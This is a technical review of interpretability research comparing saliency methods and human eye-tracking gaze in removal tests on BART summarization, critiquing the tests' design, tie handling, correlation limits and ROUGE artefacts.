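| Attention | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Input gradient | 3.74 | 2.19 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.52 | 2.08 | 1.56 | 3.46 |

Integrated gradients did best in every column. When the summarizer was given only the 16 tokens this method selected, its loss was 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.12, compared with 0.03 for 16 random tokens. Attention ranked about third, better than its reputation suggests. Whole sentences helped BART much more than isolated tokens did. A single sentence chosen by integrated gradients reduced the loss to 1.68, and one chosen at random reduced it to 2.99.

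Masking 16 random tokens also raised the loss sharply, from 0.92 to 2.89, nearly as much as masking the 16 tokens that occlusion ranked highest. Removing four whole sentences at random takes away far more text but raised the loss only to 1.49. Most of the damage from random masks therefore probably comes from the scattered mask tokens, which make the text unnatural, and only a little from the missing information. Xu and Durrett had chosen masks to avoid ungrammatical sentences, and BART had learned to fill in masks during pre-training, but the masks were evidently still harmful.

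The useful figure is therefore the difference from the random baseline. For integrated gradients, it rises from 0.50 with one token removed to 0.57 with sixteen, while for occlusion it falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

### Words that removal can hardly change

The table below gives the probabilities of five tokens in the summary of the election article when Xu and Durrett showed the model only the source token that occlusion ranked highest, and when they masked only that token.

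| Summary token | Top-ranked source token | No article | Only the top token | Whole article | Top token masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| for | Labour | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| S (of "Sadiq") | Khan | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When BART predicts the word "for", the summary so far reads "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote", and "for" is the obvious next word. BART gives it a probability of 0.98 with the article and 0.96 without. Removing the whole article therefore raises the loss by only 0.02, compared with about 4.6 for "Cameron". Because the difference is so small, a perfect ranking of the source words could hardly do better than a random one here. The small drop to 0.91 when "Labour" is masked isn't evidence that the prediction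 depends on "Labour". The probability is higher with no article at all, so the masked article must be making the prediction slightly worse.

A source word's importance can change within one word of the summary, as the name "Sadiq Khan" shows. Masking "Khan" in the source lowers the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38. Once "Sadiq" is in the summary, BART can predict "Khan" without the article. A single ranking for the whole text would have to give the source word "Khan" the same score for both steps.

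If a removal test averages over all tokens, those like "for" dilute its result. Let $s$ be the share of tokens that depend on the source, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the average increases in loss on those tokens when the experimenter removes words by ranking A or ranking B. If the ranking makes no difference for the other tokens, the difference between the two averages over all tokens is

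$$s\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

If a fifth of the tokens are independent of the source, $s$ is 0.8, and the lead of integrated gradients over random removal at 16 tokens would shrink from 0.57 to about 0.46. That is tolerable in a study with many thousands of tokens. In a small study, the independent tokens also add random variation, which can hide a modest difference between rankings. If the rankings then score about the same, they may be equally good, or many of the words may just have been easy to guess. Xu and Durrett's first stage helps prevent this and takes little computation, with no retraining and only three runs per token.

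### Testing occlusion by removal

Occlusion ranks source words by removing them one at a time and measuring the damage. If a test of its ranking also removes just one word, in the same way, it repeats this calculation. Occlusion must then score best, because at every generation step its top-ranked word is the one whose removal does the most damage.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, generalize this objection. They argue that any removal test is itself a saliency method that scores groups of words, so it measures the similarity between two methods, not their faithfulness. They demonstrated the bias with a BERT classifier for film reviews and three saliency methods. Leave-one-out is a form of occlusion that deletes the word. Marg replaces the word with others that BERT considers likely in its place. HEDGE scores stretches of text by replacing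 the rest of the sentence with an empty padding token. The table shows the average fall in the classifier's probability after changing the highest-scoring fifth of the words.

| Method | Test deletes the words | Test replaces them with likely ones |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 |

Each of the first two methods scored best on the test that resembles it. HEDGE scored worst on both tests, but it scored best on a test Ju and colleagues designed to pad the unimportant words, as HEDGE does. They conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare saliency methods.

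A ranking that finds words whose deletion lowers a classifier's probability has found something real about the classifier, so the objection goes too far. The objection does show that a win for occlusion is weak evidence when the test removes only one word or very few. A loss is more informative, because the test is biased in occlusion's favour.

In Xu and Durrett's results, occlusion's advantage disappears as more text is removed together. This is clearest in the test that removes whole sentences, where occlusion also scored the sentences by removing them one at a time.

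| Sentences removed | Loss, occlusion | Loss, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 2.60 |

Occlusion necessarily does best when only one sentence is removed, because it scores each sentence by the effect of removing it alone. It is behind from the third sentence onward. The effect of removing a group need not equal the sum of the effects of removing its members. In game theory terms, according to Sarpong and Commey, occlusion measures what a feature adds when all the others are present and ignores every other combination.

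A small function makes the difference exact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if two words are present and 0 if they are missing, and let the model's score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Either word is enough for a score of 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, although removing both lowers the model's score by 1. Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0), give each word

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

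These scores add up to the correct effect for the pair but are wrong for each word alone, while occlusion does the reverse. The prediction of "Cameron" in the election article is a similar case. "Minister" alone raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.90, yet masking "minister" leaves it at 0.99, presumably because "prime" and other clues remain. Since "minister" is the top-ranked token, no other token can have a noticeable occlusion score either, and tiny differences decide the rest of the ranking.

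Words or sentences can also be useful only in combination. When summarizing an article about the cyclist Atherton, BART wrote "UCI", the abbreviation for cycling's governing body, although "UCI" doesn't appear in the article. BART gave this token a probability of 0.09 when it saw only one sentence of the article and 0.16 when it saw only another. With both sentences, the probability was 0.71.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a formal criterion for this comparison, Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed. In the example above, occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$ and integrated gradients for $n = 2$. None of the methods the paper examines can satisfy it for every $n$. In an experiment with an image, removing pixels according to integrated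 gradients changed the output more than removing them according to single-pixel occlusion, once about 20 pixels were gone. Both methods can therefore be right, occlusion about single features and integrated gradients about several together.

Since no method fully meets the criterion, researchers can instead measure how closely the summed scores of random groups of features correlate with the effects of removing those groups. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that this tests the scores of all features, while most removal tests consider only the highest or lowest. There are far too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers have to sample them.

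Xu and Durrett's results for single tokens fit this account less well. Occlusion should have produced the highest loss when one token was removed, but its loss was 1.30, against 1.56 for integrated gradients. That would be impossible if the test had masked exactly what occlusion masked when scoring the tokens, so some detail must have differed, perhaps the treatment of neighbouring word pieces. Occlusion's poor result with tokens may therefore be partly an artefact.

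Integrated gradients may also have had a small advantage in the token test. Xu and Durrett describe the method's typical reference input as a text made up entirely of mask tokens. With that input, the scores add up to the effect of masking the whole article, and the token test measures the effect of masking parts of it. However, integrated gradients still overtook occlusion in the sentence test, which uses no masks, once three sentences were removed.

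## Removing gazed or salient words at each word of a summary

Xu and Durrett removed the source tokens that mattered most to BART at each step of a summary. Ikhwantri and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a second list, the source words that a person had looked at while writing the corresponding word of their own summary. They concluded that BART doesn't rely on the words that people consult at the same point, but this result depends heavily on how they divided the gaze record and ranked the words nobody had looked at.

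### The writers, the texts and the models

The experiment needs recordings of people writing summaries, and few exist. Ikhwantri and colleagues used two collections, CS19 and IELTS33. In the thesis, Ikhwantri added a third, SSG23.

| | CS19 | IELTS33 | SSG23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 13 | 11 | 30 |
| Source texts | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Summaries | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Average source length in words | 141 | 867 | 464 |
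| Average source length in sentences | 6.3 | 15 | 21.5 |
| Length of summary relative to source | 80% | 22% | 25% |
| Average writing time in minutes | 6 | 14 | 20.7 |

CS19 comes from Sahoo and Carl's (2019) study of copying, paraphrasing and summarizing, *Lexical Representation & Retrieval on Monolingual Interpretative text production*. Four of its six source texts are news items, including the one on the cost of living in Britain, and the other two are encyclopedia texts on sociology. A summary at 80% of the original length leaves out only about one sentence, so the task was close to paraphrasing.

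For IELTS33, people at a British university, most of them native or near-native speakers of English, summarized three texts from the IELTS language exam, on noise, twentieth-century architecture and endangered languages. The figures in the table imply that these texts average 58 words per sentence, compared with about 22 in the other two collections. Either the sentences are very long or the program that split the texts missed some boundaries. If it missed boundaries, removing one "sentence" from an IELTS33 text would remove several real sentences.

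The writers in SSG23 were students at a Japanese university who spoke English as a second language. One text described a water purifier and the other the effect of short naps on memory. The students first watched a 25-minute video on summarizing, then read the text and highlighted the important passages. They wrote their summaries with the text and the highlights still on the screen. On average, they typed 902 characters and deleted 278 of them. Ikhwantri compared the summaries by the students and by BART without fine-tuning with summaries by experts. Their ROUGE-1 scores, a rough measure of similarity, were almost the same, at 0.413 for the students and 0.414 for BART.

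An experimenter could also use the highlights to remove the words that people marked as important, as a test. The earlier gaze studies lacked this test, and Ikhwantri didn't run it.

The models were pre-trained BART without fine-tuning, BART fine-tuned on XSum, and DistilBART, a smaller copy of the fine-tuned model. None of them was trained on the gaze data. Ikhwantri and colleagues scored the source words by gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and last-layer attention, using forced decoding.

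### Matching glances to written words

Ikhwantri and colleagues used two ways of dividing the gaze record into one segment per summary word.

The simpler way divides the session into equal time slices, one for each word of the summary, and matches them to the words in order. In SSG23, the average session lasts 25.7 minutes and the average summary has 119 tokens, so each slice would last about 13 seconds. This method assumes that people write at a constant speed. If someone thinks for two minutes before typing the fifth word, the slices for all later words don't match the times when those words were typed.

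The other way uses the keystrokes: a word's segment runs from the first key press that contributed to the word to the last, including later corrections. This ties the segment to the writing of the word, but it leaves out the pauses between words. Suppose a writer studies the source for six seconds and then types "inflation" in two seconds while watching the letters appear. The writer looked at the source only before the first keystroke, so "inflation" gets no source fixations. If the writer fixes a typo in the word three minutes later, its segment expands to three minutes and includes everything the writer looked at for other words in the meantime.

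Translation researchers measure this delay and call it the eye-key span. Carl and Schaeffer, in *The Eye-Key Span as a Measure for Translation Complexity*, describe it as the time between looking at a source word and typing the first keystroke of its translation. If people who summarize also look before they type, a segment that starts at the first keystroke systematically misses the most relevant glances.

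In CS19 and IELTS33, the saliency scores almost always agreed better with gaze from keystroke segments than with gaze from time slices. In SSG23, the gradient-based methods mostly agreed better with gaze from time slices. Ikhwantri attributes this to the students looking at their own summaries more often than at the source, which left few source fixations in the keystroke segments.

The totals in the thesis don't quite support this. The students made an average of 658 fixations on the source and 649 on the summary. They made more fixations on the summary than on the source for the text about the water purifier (674 against 545), but fewer for the one about naps (623 against 776). The explanation could still be right, because the source total seems to include the first reading, before the students began typing. If typing one word takes two seconds, 119 words take about four of the 26 minutes.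 Even if the source fixations were spread evenly over the session, fewer than one per typed word would fall within those four minutes.

Time slices contain more fixations, but still only about 5.5 each on average (658 source fixations divided by 119 summary tokens), for a source of 464 words. This average appears in neither work, though having so few fixations per slice affects both the correlations and the removal test.

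### How far gaze and saliency agree at each step

For each word of a summary, Ikhwantri and colleagues correlated the saliency scores of the source words with the writer's fixation counts in the matching segment. To compare sentences, they first averaged both measures over the words in each sentence. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for fine-tuned BART.

| Collection and method | Words, time slices | Words, keystrokes | Sentences, time slices | Sentences, keystrokes |
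|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS19, attention | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.297 | 0.553 |
| CS19, gradient | 0.075 | 0.111 | 0.282 | 0.525 |
| CS19, integrated gradients | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.280 | 0.506 |
| IELTS33, attention | 0.024 | 0.041 | −0.012 | 0.063 |
| IELTS33, gradient | −0.008 | 0.006 | 0.074 | 0.176 |
| IELTS33, integrated gradients | −0.005 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.146 |
| SSG23, attention | 0.009 | 0.028 | −0.100 | 0.072 |
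| SSG23, gradient | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.229 | 0.083 |
| SSG23, integrated gradients | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.247 | 0.098 |

Occlusion never exceeded 0.10, and random rankings stayed close to zero. Ikhwantri and colleagues describe attention as the most promising method. That holds for CS19, but both gradient methods did better for sentences in IELTS33.

The values for words are very low. When the researchers compared one ranking for the whole text with the summed fixations of all its writers, attention reached 0.545 in CS19 and 0.395 in IELTS33. They suspect that a single word is too small a unit. Another reason is that a per-step comparison uses a few seconds of one person's gaze, which is much noisier than several people's gaze over a whole session.

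Ties between words also limit the correlation. In each segment, nearly all source words have a fixation count of zero and so share the same rank. A saliency method gives them different scores, so the two rankings can't agree perfectly. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) argues that correlations between counts with many zeros are meaningful only when compared with the highest and lowest values possible. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) makes the same point about zero-inflated data in general.

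Here the upper limit is easy to work out. If $t$ of the $n$ source words have no fixations and the saliency scores contain no ties, the correlation cannot exceed

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{n^3 - n}}$$

The following table applies the formula to a writer who looks at five different source words per segment. Five is an assumed number, close to the average for time slices in SSG23.

| Collection | Source words | Upper limit | Correlation found for attention, keystrokes |
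|---|---|---|---|
| CS19 | 141 | 0.32 | 0.184 |
| IELTS33 | 867 | 0.13 | 0.041 |
| SSG23 | 464 | 0.18 | 0.028 |

The correlation in CS19 is more than half of its upper limit, so the agreement is fairly strong by this measure. The correlation in IELTS33 is less than a quarter of the one in CS19, but almost a third of its own upper limit. Text length alone therefore accounts for part of the gap between the two collections. Keystroke segments probably contain fewer than five fixated words, which would lower the limits further.

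The sentence-level correlation of 0.553 in CS19 is high, given that the limit is about 0.65 if a writer looks at only one of six sentences during a segment. This is probably because both the writer and BART go through the text in order. The summaries are almost as long as the source, so the writer is probably near the first sentence when typing the tenth word and near the last sentence when typing the hundredth. BART's attention follows the same path because it receives the writer's words so far and has to predict the next one. A rule that always picked the sentence at the same relative position might match gaze about as well, but Ikhwantri and colleagues didn't test one.

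The averaging may also raise the figure a little. Ikhwantri and colleagues converted each correlation $r$ to Fisher's $z$,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

averaged the $z$ values and converted the result back. This gives extra weight to correlations near 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.66 instead of 0.5. With only six sentences, individual correlations vary widely, so this matters more for sentences than for words. A further uncertainty concerns segments in which the writer never looked at the source. Spearman's correlation is undefined there because all the counts are equal, and neither work explains how it handled these cases.

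### The removal procedure

For the removal test, the researchers took each human summary and went through it word by word:

1. Rank the source tokens for the current summary word. The attention ranking uses BART's attention weights at this step, and the two gaze rankings use the writer's fixation counts in the word's time slice or keystroke segment. A random ranking serves as the baseline.
2. Replace the top $k$ tokens with mask tokens, for values of $k$ up to 50. In the version with sentences, delete the top $k$ sentences, up to four.
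3. Give BART the altered source and the human summary up to the current word, and have it predict that word.
4. Restore the source and move on to the next summary word, whatever BART predicted.
5. After the last word, join the predictions into one text and calculate its ROUGE scores against human summaries.

In the thesis, Ikhwantri also removed clause-like segments of sentences, up to eight at a time.

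The text from step 5 is odd because BART continues from the words of the human summary instead of its own. For example, if the human summary is "Food prices rise faster than wages", BART might predict "Inflation" at the first step, "prices" after "Food", "are" after "Food prices", and the remaining three words correctly. The result is "Inflation prices are faster than wages", with a ROUGE-1 of 0.67. Xu and Durrett excluded words such as "than", which BART can guess without the source, but Ikhwantri and colleagues included them.

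They also replaced Xu and Durrett's measure, the loss, with ROUGE because ROUGE reflects the quality of a summary more directly. But ROUGE is a coarser measure for a removal test. If masking lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.99 to 0.40 and the word is still BART's first choice, the loss rises by 0.91 but ROUGE doesn't change.

One detail of the procedure is puzzling. Ikhwantri writes in the thesis that choosing the most probable word at each step (greedy decoding) produced nonsense even with forced decoding, and that beam search was used instead. Beam search keeps several partial texts in play and looks for the one with the highest total probability. This normally helps because an early choice affects the later ones. In forced decoding, however, the probabilities $p_i$ at step $i$ depend only on the human words, so

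$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i(w_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{w_i} \log p_i(w_i)$$

The best sequence consists of the best word at each step, which is what greedy decoding finds. If beam search gave different text, either an additional rule applied, such as a ban on repeated word pairs, or BART's own predictions somehow influenced later steps, but the thesis doesn't specify which.

### What happened to the summaries

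In CS19 and IELTS33, removing the words with the most attention lowered ROUGE much more than removing random words. Removing the words that people had looked at lowered it less than attention-based removal did, and often less than random removal. It made little difference whether the gaze came from time slices or keystroke segments. Ikhwantri and colleagues were surprised by the result for random words. They show curves for pre-trained and fine-tuned BART but don't list the values, so the exact gaps are unknown.

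The curves fell more gently in IELTS33 than in CS19, which the researchers attribute to IELTS33's longer texts. Fifty tokens are about 35% of an average CS19 text, 6% of an IELTS33 text and 11% of an SSG23 text. Four sentences are 63%, 27% and 19%, respectively. The same $k$ therefore removes very different shares of a text, so the curves for the three collections aren't directly comparable.

SSG23 was an exception, because removing tokens by gaze from time slices lowered ROUGE about as much as removing them by attention or by gaze from keystroke segments. Ikhwantri suggests this might be because saliency in SSG23 agrees better with time slices than with keystrokes. That is true of the gradient methods, but the removal test doesn't include them. It uses attention, which agrees slightly better with keystrokes (0.028 against 0.009 for tokens with fine-tuned BART), and both values are close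 to zero. The exception remains unexplained, though all 53 summaries are of the same two texts, so a peculiarity of one text could be enough to produce it.

Neither work reports a significance test or a confidence interval for any removal curve, although the conference paper's abstract states that gaze-based removal "does not significantly degrade performance" compared with saliency-based removal. In the thesis, Ikhwantri did use permutation tests for the reading tasks.

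When pre-trained BART summarized the six CS19 texts without any removal or forcing, its average ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.279 for one text to 0.539 for another. This spread gives the overall average a standard error of about 0.04. Differences between rankings should be steadier because every ranking is tested on the same texts, but checking this would require the results for each text. The large gap between attention and random removal is probably real, but the smaller gap between random and gaze-based removal is less certain, particularly because it appeared only "often".

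Fine-tuned BART scored higher than pre-trained BART in this test, but lower when the models wrote summaries freely. Ikhwantri and colleagues connect this higher score with the fine-tuned model's higher correlation with gaze in the whole-text comparison. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning had trained the model to predict the next word of a human summary from the words before it, which is also the task in forced decoding.

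### Fifty removed tokens and five fixations

Most of the tokens removed by the gaze-based method are ones the writer didn't look at, a problem neither work discusses. In SSG23, a time slice contains an average of 5.5 fixations on the source, so the writer looked at no more than 5.5 different source words on average, and fewer if the eyes returned to the same word. If each word is one token, then on average at least 44.5 of the top 50 tokens removed (89%) had no fixations during that slice. BART splits some words into several tokens, but even if every fixated word counted as two, 39 of the 50 would have no fixations.

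The same calculation isn't possible for the other two collections, because the works don't give their average fixation counts, but the writing times suggest a similar result. An IELTS33 summary has about 190 words and took 14 minutes to write, or between four and five seconds per word. At three or four fixations a second, even a writer who never looked away from the source could not fixate 50 words in that time.

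A program picking 50 tokens must therefore choose most of them from a large group with a count of zero. Neither work describes how it chose among these tied tokens, though the choice can determine the result. If the program breaks ties at random, gaze-based removal at $k = 50$ is almost the same as random removal, and their curves should nearly overlap. If the program leaves tied tokens in text order, it masks the few fixated words plus an unbroken block of about 45 tokens at the start of the text, or at the end if it sorts the other way. The block would be nearly the same at every generation step, and BART would receive almost all of the remaining text intact.

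Breaking ties in text order could matter a great deal, because masking 16 random tokens did far more damage in Xu and Durrett's test than masking the first 16 tokens of the article. Ikhwantri and colleagues' random baseline gives every token a different rank, so it has no ties and its masks are scattered over the whole text. With ties broken in text order, random removal would be more harmful than gaze-based removal even if BART depended on the gazed words as much as on any others.

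That would explain the surprising part of the result, that removing gazed words does less damage than removing random words. If the gazed words were merely unimportant to BART, removing them should do about as much damage, since most random words are also unimportant for any one step. So either people look at words that are even less useful to BART than average, or the removal itself is less disruptive. The second explanation seems more likely, but confirming it would require the code or a new run.

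The problem is smaller when $k$ is small. Up to about $k = 5$, most of the removed words can be fixated ones, at least with time slices. During a keystroke segment, the writer may not look at the source at all, and then the order of tied tokens determines every removal, even at $k = 1$. Removing sentences is less affected because there are far fewer of them, but if the writer reads only one sentence during a segment, all the others are still tied.

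To make the test much clearer, the experimenter could remove only the words the writer fixated and compare this with removing the same number of other words (choosing a fair random baseline is a separate problem). The experimenter could also count the glances shortly before the first keystroke, when the writer was probably deciding what to type.

### Do models look at different words than people?

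The removal test shows that words with high attention matter more to BART's next prediction than words chosen at random, and that the gaze rankings, as Ikhwantri and colleagues built them, don't identify such words. It doesn't establish their conclusion that summarization models use different input words than humans do when generating a summary. The gaze rankings could also have failed because the segments missed the relevant glances, or because people had never looked at most of the removed words.

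The researchers' own correlations are also evidence against a general difference between what BART and the writers attend to. In CS19, the sentences that BART attended to at a given word were often the ones the writer was looking at. BART and the writer may attend to different words within the same sentence, but then the conclusion has to be limited to words.

The comparison between attention and gaze also favors attention. The attention ranking comes from BART itself, at the step being tested and given the same preceding words of the human summary, while the gaze ranking comes from a person who knew nothing about BART. This gives attention an advantage in finding the words BART needs, much as occlusion has an advantage when a test removes single words. The attention of a different summarization model might also do worse than BART's own, but that would not prove that the two models summarize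 from different words. Including such a ranking would show how much of the gap between attention and gaze is specific to humans.

Forced decoding may hide some of BART's dependence on gazed words, because the preceding words of the human summary can make up for missing source words. In the thesis, Ikhwantri offers this as a reason for the weak effect of gaze, after finding a stronger effect for tokens when BART continued from its own output.

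The experiment also can't show which saliency method is most faithful, because the removal curves include attention but not the gradient, integrated gradients or occlusion, although the researchers had computed scores for all of them. In Xu and Durrett's test on XSum, integrated gradients found more important tokens than attention did, and the same could well be true here.

Even if BART doesn't rely on gazed words, those words could still be useful for summarizing. *EyeLayer* (2026) adds a component trained on eye-tracking data to language models that summarize program code. The summaries were better than those from ordinary fine-tuning, and smaller models gained more than larger ones. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gaze data rather than the extra component itself. If the gaze data did help, it would mean that programmers look at parts of the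 code that models can use but don't attend to enough by themselves. A removal test would miss this, since it only detects what a model already relies on.

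## The same comparison when the model writes its own summary

In the thesis, Ikhwantri repeated the removal test with free decoding. This time, removing the tokens people had looked at did about as much damage as removing the tokens with the most attention. Ikhwantri attributes the change mainly to the decoding, but the two tests differ in other ways that could explain it.

### One ranking for the whole text

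For whole-text removal, Ikhwantri ranked the source words by their maximum or mean saliency score over all generation steps, and computed gaze scores by adding up the fixations of everyone who had summarized the text, starting from each person's first keystroke. For clause-like segments and sentences, both scores are averages over their tokens. The table gives the Spearman correlations with gaze for fine-tuned BART. The last row is a baseline that ranks words only by their position in the text.

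| Method and pooling | Tokens, CS19 | Tokens, IELTS33 | Tokens, SSG23 | Segments, CS19 | Segments, IELTS33 | Segments, SSG23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, maximum | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.353 | 0.098 | 0.044 | −0.190 |
| Attention, mean | 0.488 | 0.281 | 0.301 | −0.026 | 0.104 | −0.082 |
| Gradient, maximum | 0.441 | 0.269 | 0.145 | 0.111 | −0.069 | −0.158 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.227 | 0.050 | 0.069 | −0.165 | −0.182 | −0.237 |
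| Integrated gradients, maximum | 0.433 | 0.222 | 0.181 | 0.165 | −0.029 | −0.301 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.238 | 0.064 | 0.118 | −0.224 | −0.186 | −0.421 |
| Position in the text | −0.541 | −0.319 | −0.269 | 0.543 | 0.236 | 0.173 |

Ikhwantri concludes that the mean is inappropriate here. This is convincing for the gradient methods, but the choice matters much less for attention, and with pre-trained BART the mean did better in CS19 (0.477 against 0.420). The mean is also closer to how the gaze data are computed, since fixations are added up over the whole session and the maximum keeps only a single moment.

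In all three collections, the position baseline correlates negatively with gaze for tokens and positively for segments. Averaging tokens into segments is very unlikely to turn −0.54 into 0.54, so positions were probably ranked in opposite directions in the two calculations. If so, position alone matches gaze in CS19 about as closely as attention does.

For the saliency methods, most of the agreement at the token level disappears at the segment level. Ikhwantri suspects this is because of the way BART splits long words into pieces. Alternatively, BART and the writers may agree on which words within a clause matter, such as nouns rather than articles, but not on which clauses matter. Averaging over a clause removes the agreement about words and leaves only any agreement about clauses.

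The sentence correlations are too noisy to settle this. CS19 has only six texts of about six sentences each, so the average correlation would have a standard error of about 0.18 by chance alone, and Ikhwantri's random ranking reached 0.292. Attention reached 0.251 with the maximum and 0.659 with the mean, and only 0.659 is clearly above chance.

### Removing the words once

Ikhwantri then removed the top-ranked tokens (up to 50), segments (up to eight) or sentences (up to four) and had BART summarize what was left. BART used beam search, could not repeat a pair of tokens, and had to stay within five tokens of the human summary's length. The paper again plots the results as ROUGE curves without listing the values.

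In CS19, the attention and gaze curves fell together and mostly overlapped for the first six tokens, two segments or three sentences removed. In IELTS33 and SSG23, removing tokens by gaze lowered ROUGE about as much as removing them by attention, and sometimes more. This is the opposite of the per-step result in the first two collections, where gaze-based removal often did less harm than random removal.

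The curves may agree partly because both rankings remove the same words. The thesis doesn't report the overlap, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 30 of the top 50 tokens would be on both lists in a CS19 text (18 by chance), and about 10 in an IELTS33 text (3 by chance). The IELTS33 result is therefore more informative, because removing the top gaze-ranked tokens did similar damage even though most of them weren't on the attention list. The tokens on the two lists may still have had something simple in common, such as being content words. A random baseline that draws only from content words would show whether the writers' gaze adds anything beyond that.

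Removing segments or sentences from the IELTS33 texts by attention or gaze hardly changed the score, while removing them at random or from the start of the text raised it. Attention and gaze may therefore have found something useful, since removing what they selected left the score lower than random removal did. In SSG23, however, gaze-based removal sometimes did less damage than random removal. Ikhwantri wonders whether the important information is spread evenly through those texts. That would explain why gaze did no better than chance, but not why it did worse.

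### A summary that improves as its source disappears

For one case, Ikhwantri lists the scores, and they show how a rise can come about. The source is the news item on the cost of living in Britain whose eight segments appear in the first table of this report, and the model is pre-trained BART. One participant's summary serves as the reference:

- Its first sentence is about inflation and interest rates forcing companies to raise prices.
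- Its second puts the extra cost at 30 thousand pounds per family and expects no decrease.
- Its third doubts that the banks and the government will help.

The ROUGE scores are low enough to work out how many words each output shares with this reference. If the human summary has $h$ words, the model's has $m$, and they share $c$, then

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2c}{h+m}$$

The human summary has 40 words. With no words removed, ROUGE-1 is 0.137, which fits a 33-word output that shares five words with the human summary, since 2 × 5 / (40 + 33) = 0.137. The same calculation gives the other counts in the table.

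| Segments removed | ROUGE-1, by attention | Shared words | ROUGE-1, by gaze | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 5 | 0.137 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 7 | 0.240 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 7 | 0.187 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 10 | 0.187 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 6 | 0.187 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.179 | 6 | 0.110 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.103 | 4 | 0.119 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 4 | 0.119 | 4 |

Removing the four segments with the most attention almost doubled ROUGE-1. Those segments cover the record rise in food and fuel prices, interest rates, the Bank of England's struggle with inflation, and the nurses' complaint about the government. They contain most of what the participant's first and third sentences are about, so BART scored higher despite losing much of the relevant content.

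The rise amounts to five more shared words. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, stayed at about 0.11 (four words both times). Many of the matches may be trivial, because "and", "to", "the", "are", "is" and "in" make up 14 of the participant's 40 words. Such words also keep the score above zero. With only one segment left, BART's output still shared four words with the reference, one fewer than when BART had the whole article.

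BART may have copied part of the article instead of summarizing it. Copying 33 words from near the beginning, starting with "British families", would produce exactly the three ROUGE scores in the thesis for the unaltered text. Copying would be unsurprising for pre-trained BART, which learned to restore damaged texts rather than to summarize. Much of the article also seems to have made no difference to BART's output. In the gaze column, all three ROUGE scores stay the same between two and five removed segments, so BART probably wrote the same text each time, even as the segments about inflation and the Bank of England were removed.

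A rise after removal therefore shows only that the new output happens to share more words with one person's summary, not that the removed words were unimportant or harmful to BART. In an average over many summaries, such rises can cancel out falls. Comparing each output with the one BART wrote from the full source would avoid this, as would scoring a fixed text instead of a new one.

This case is extreme because pre-trained BART did worse on this article than on any other in CS19. Its average ROUGE-1 across participants was 0.279, and its score for this participant is half that. Texts with higher starting scores have more room to fall. The table also contains an error. Removing eight segments leaves nothing of the article under either ranking, so both columns should end with the same score. The last row probably repeats the one before it.

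### Does forced decoding explain the difference?

Ikhwantri's explanation is that forced decoding gives BART the correct preceding words of the summary at every step, so BART relies on those words and needs the source less. Removing the words people looked at would then have little effect, but it would have more when BART has to rely on its own output.

The evidence cited for this comes from machine translation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each prediction between the source sentence and the prefix. The method preserves the total, so at each generation step $t$

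$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

They averaged the shares over 1,000 English–French sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew. They expected this because a longer prefix makes it clearer what to translate next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with.

They then compared prefixes from human translations with prefixes the model had written. The source contributed a larger share with the model's own prefixes, and its contribution was concentrated on fewer words. This supports Ikhwantri's account, because it means a model draws less on the source in forced decoding.

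However, the reason doesn't seem to be that the human prefix is correct. Voita and colleagues also tried prefixes from unrelated sentences, which are wrong by design, and the share of the source dropped sharply, even with a one-token prefix. They suggest that the model's own translations are easier to continue because they contain fewer rare words and simpler sentences. On this view, a human summary makes BART rely on the prefix because the summary is unlike what BART would write.

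Ikhwantri also refers to exposure bias, the mismatch between training, in which a model continues human text, and use, in which it continues its own. Voita and colleagues tested its effect by changing how the model was trained. One method, minimum risk training, had the model produce whole translations during training and penalized the bad ones, so the model practiced continuing its own prefixes. The other replaced a tenth of the words in the training prefixes with random words. Both methods increased the source's relative contribution. Ordinary training therefore seems to encourage reliance on the prefix in both free and forced decoding, although the mismatch itself arises only in free decoding, because forced decoding has the model continue human text, as training does.

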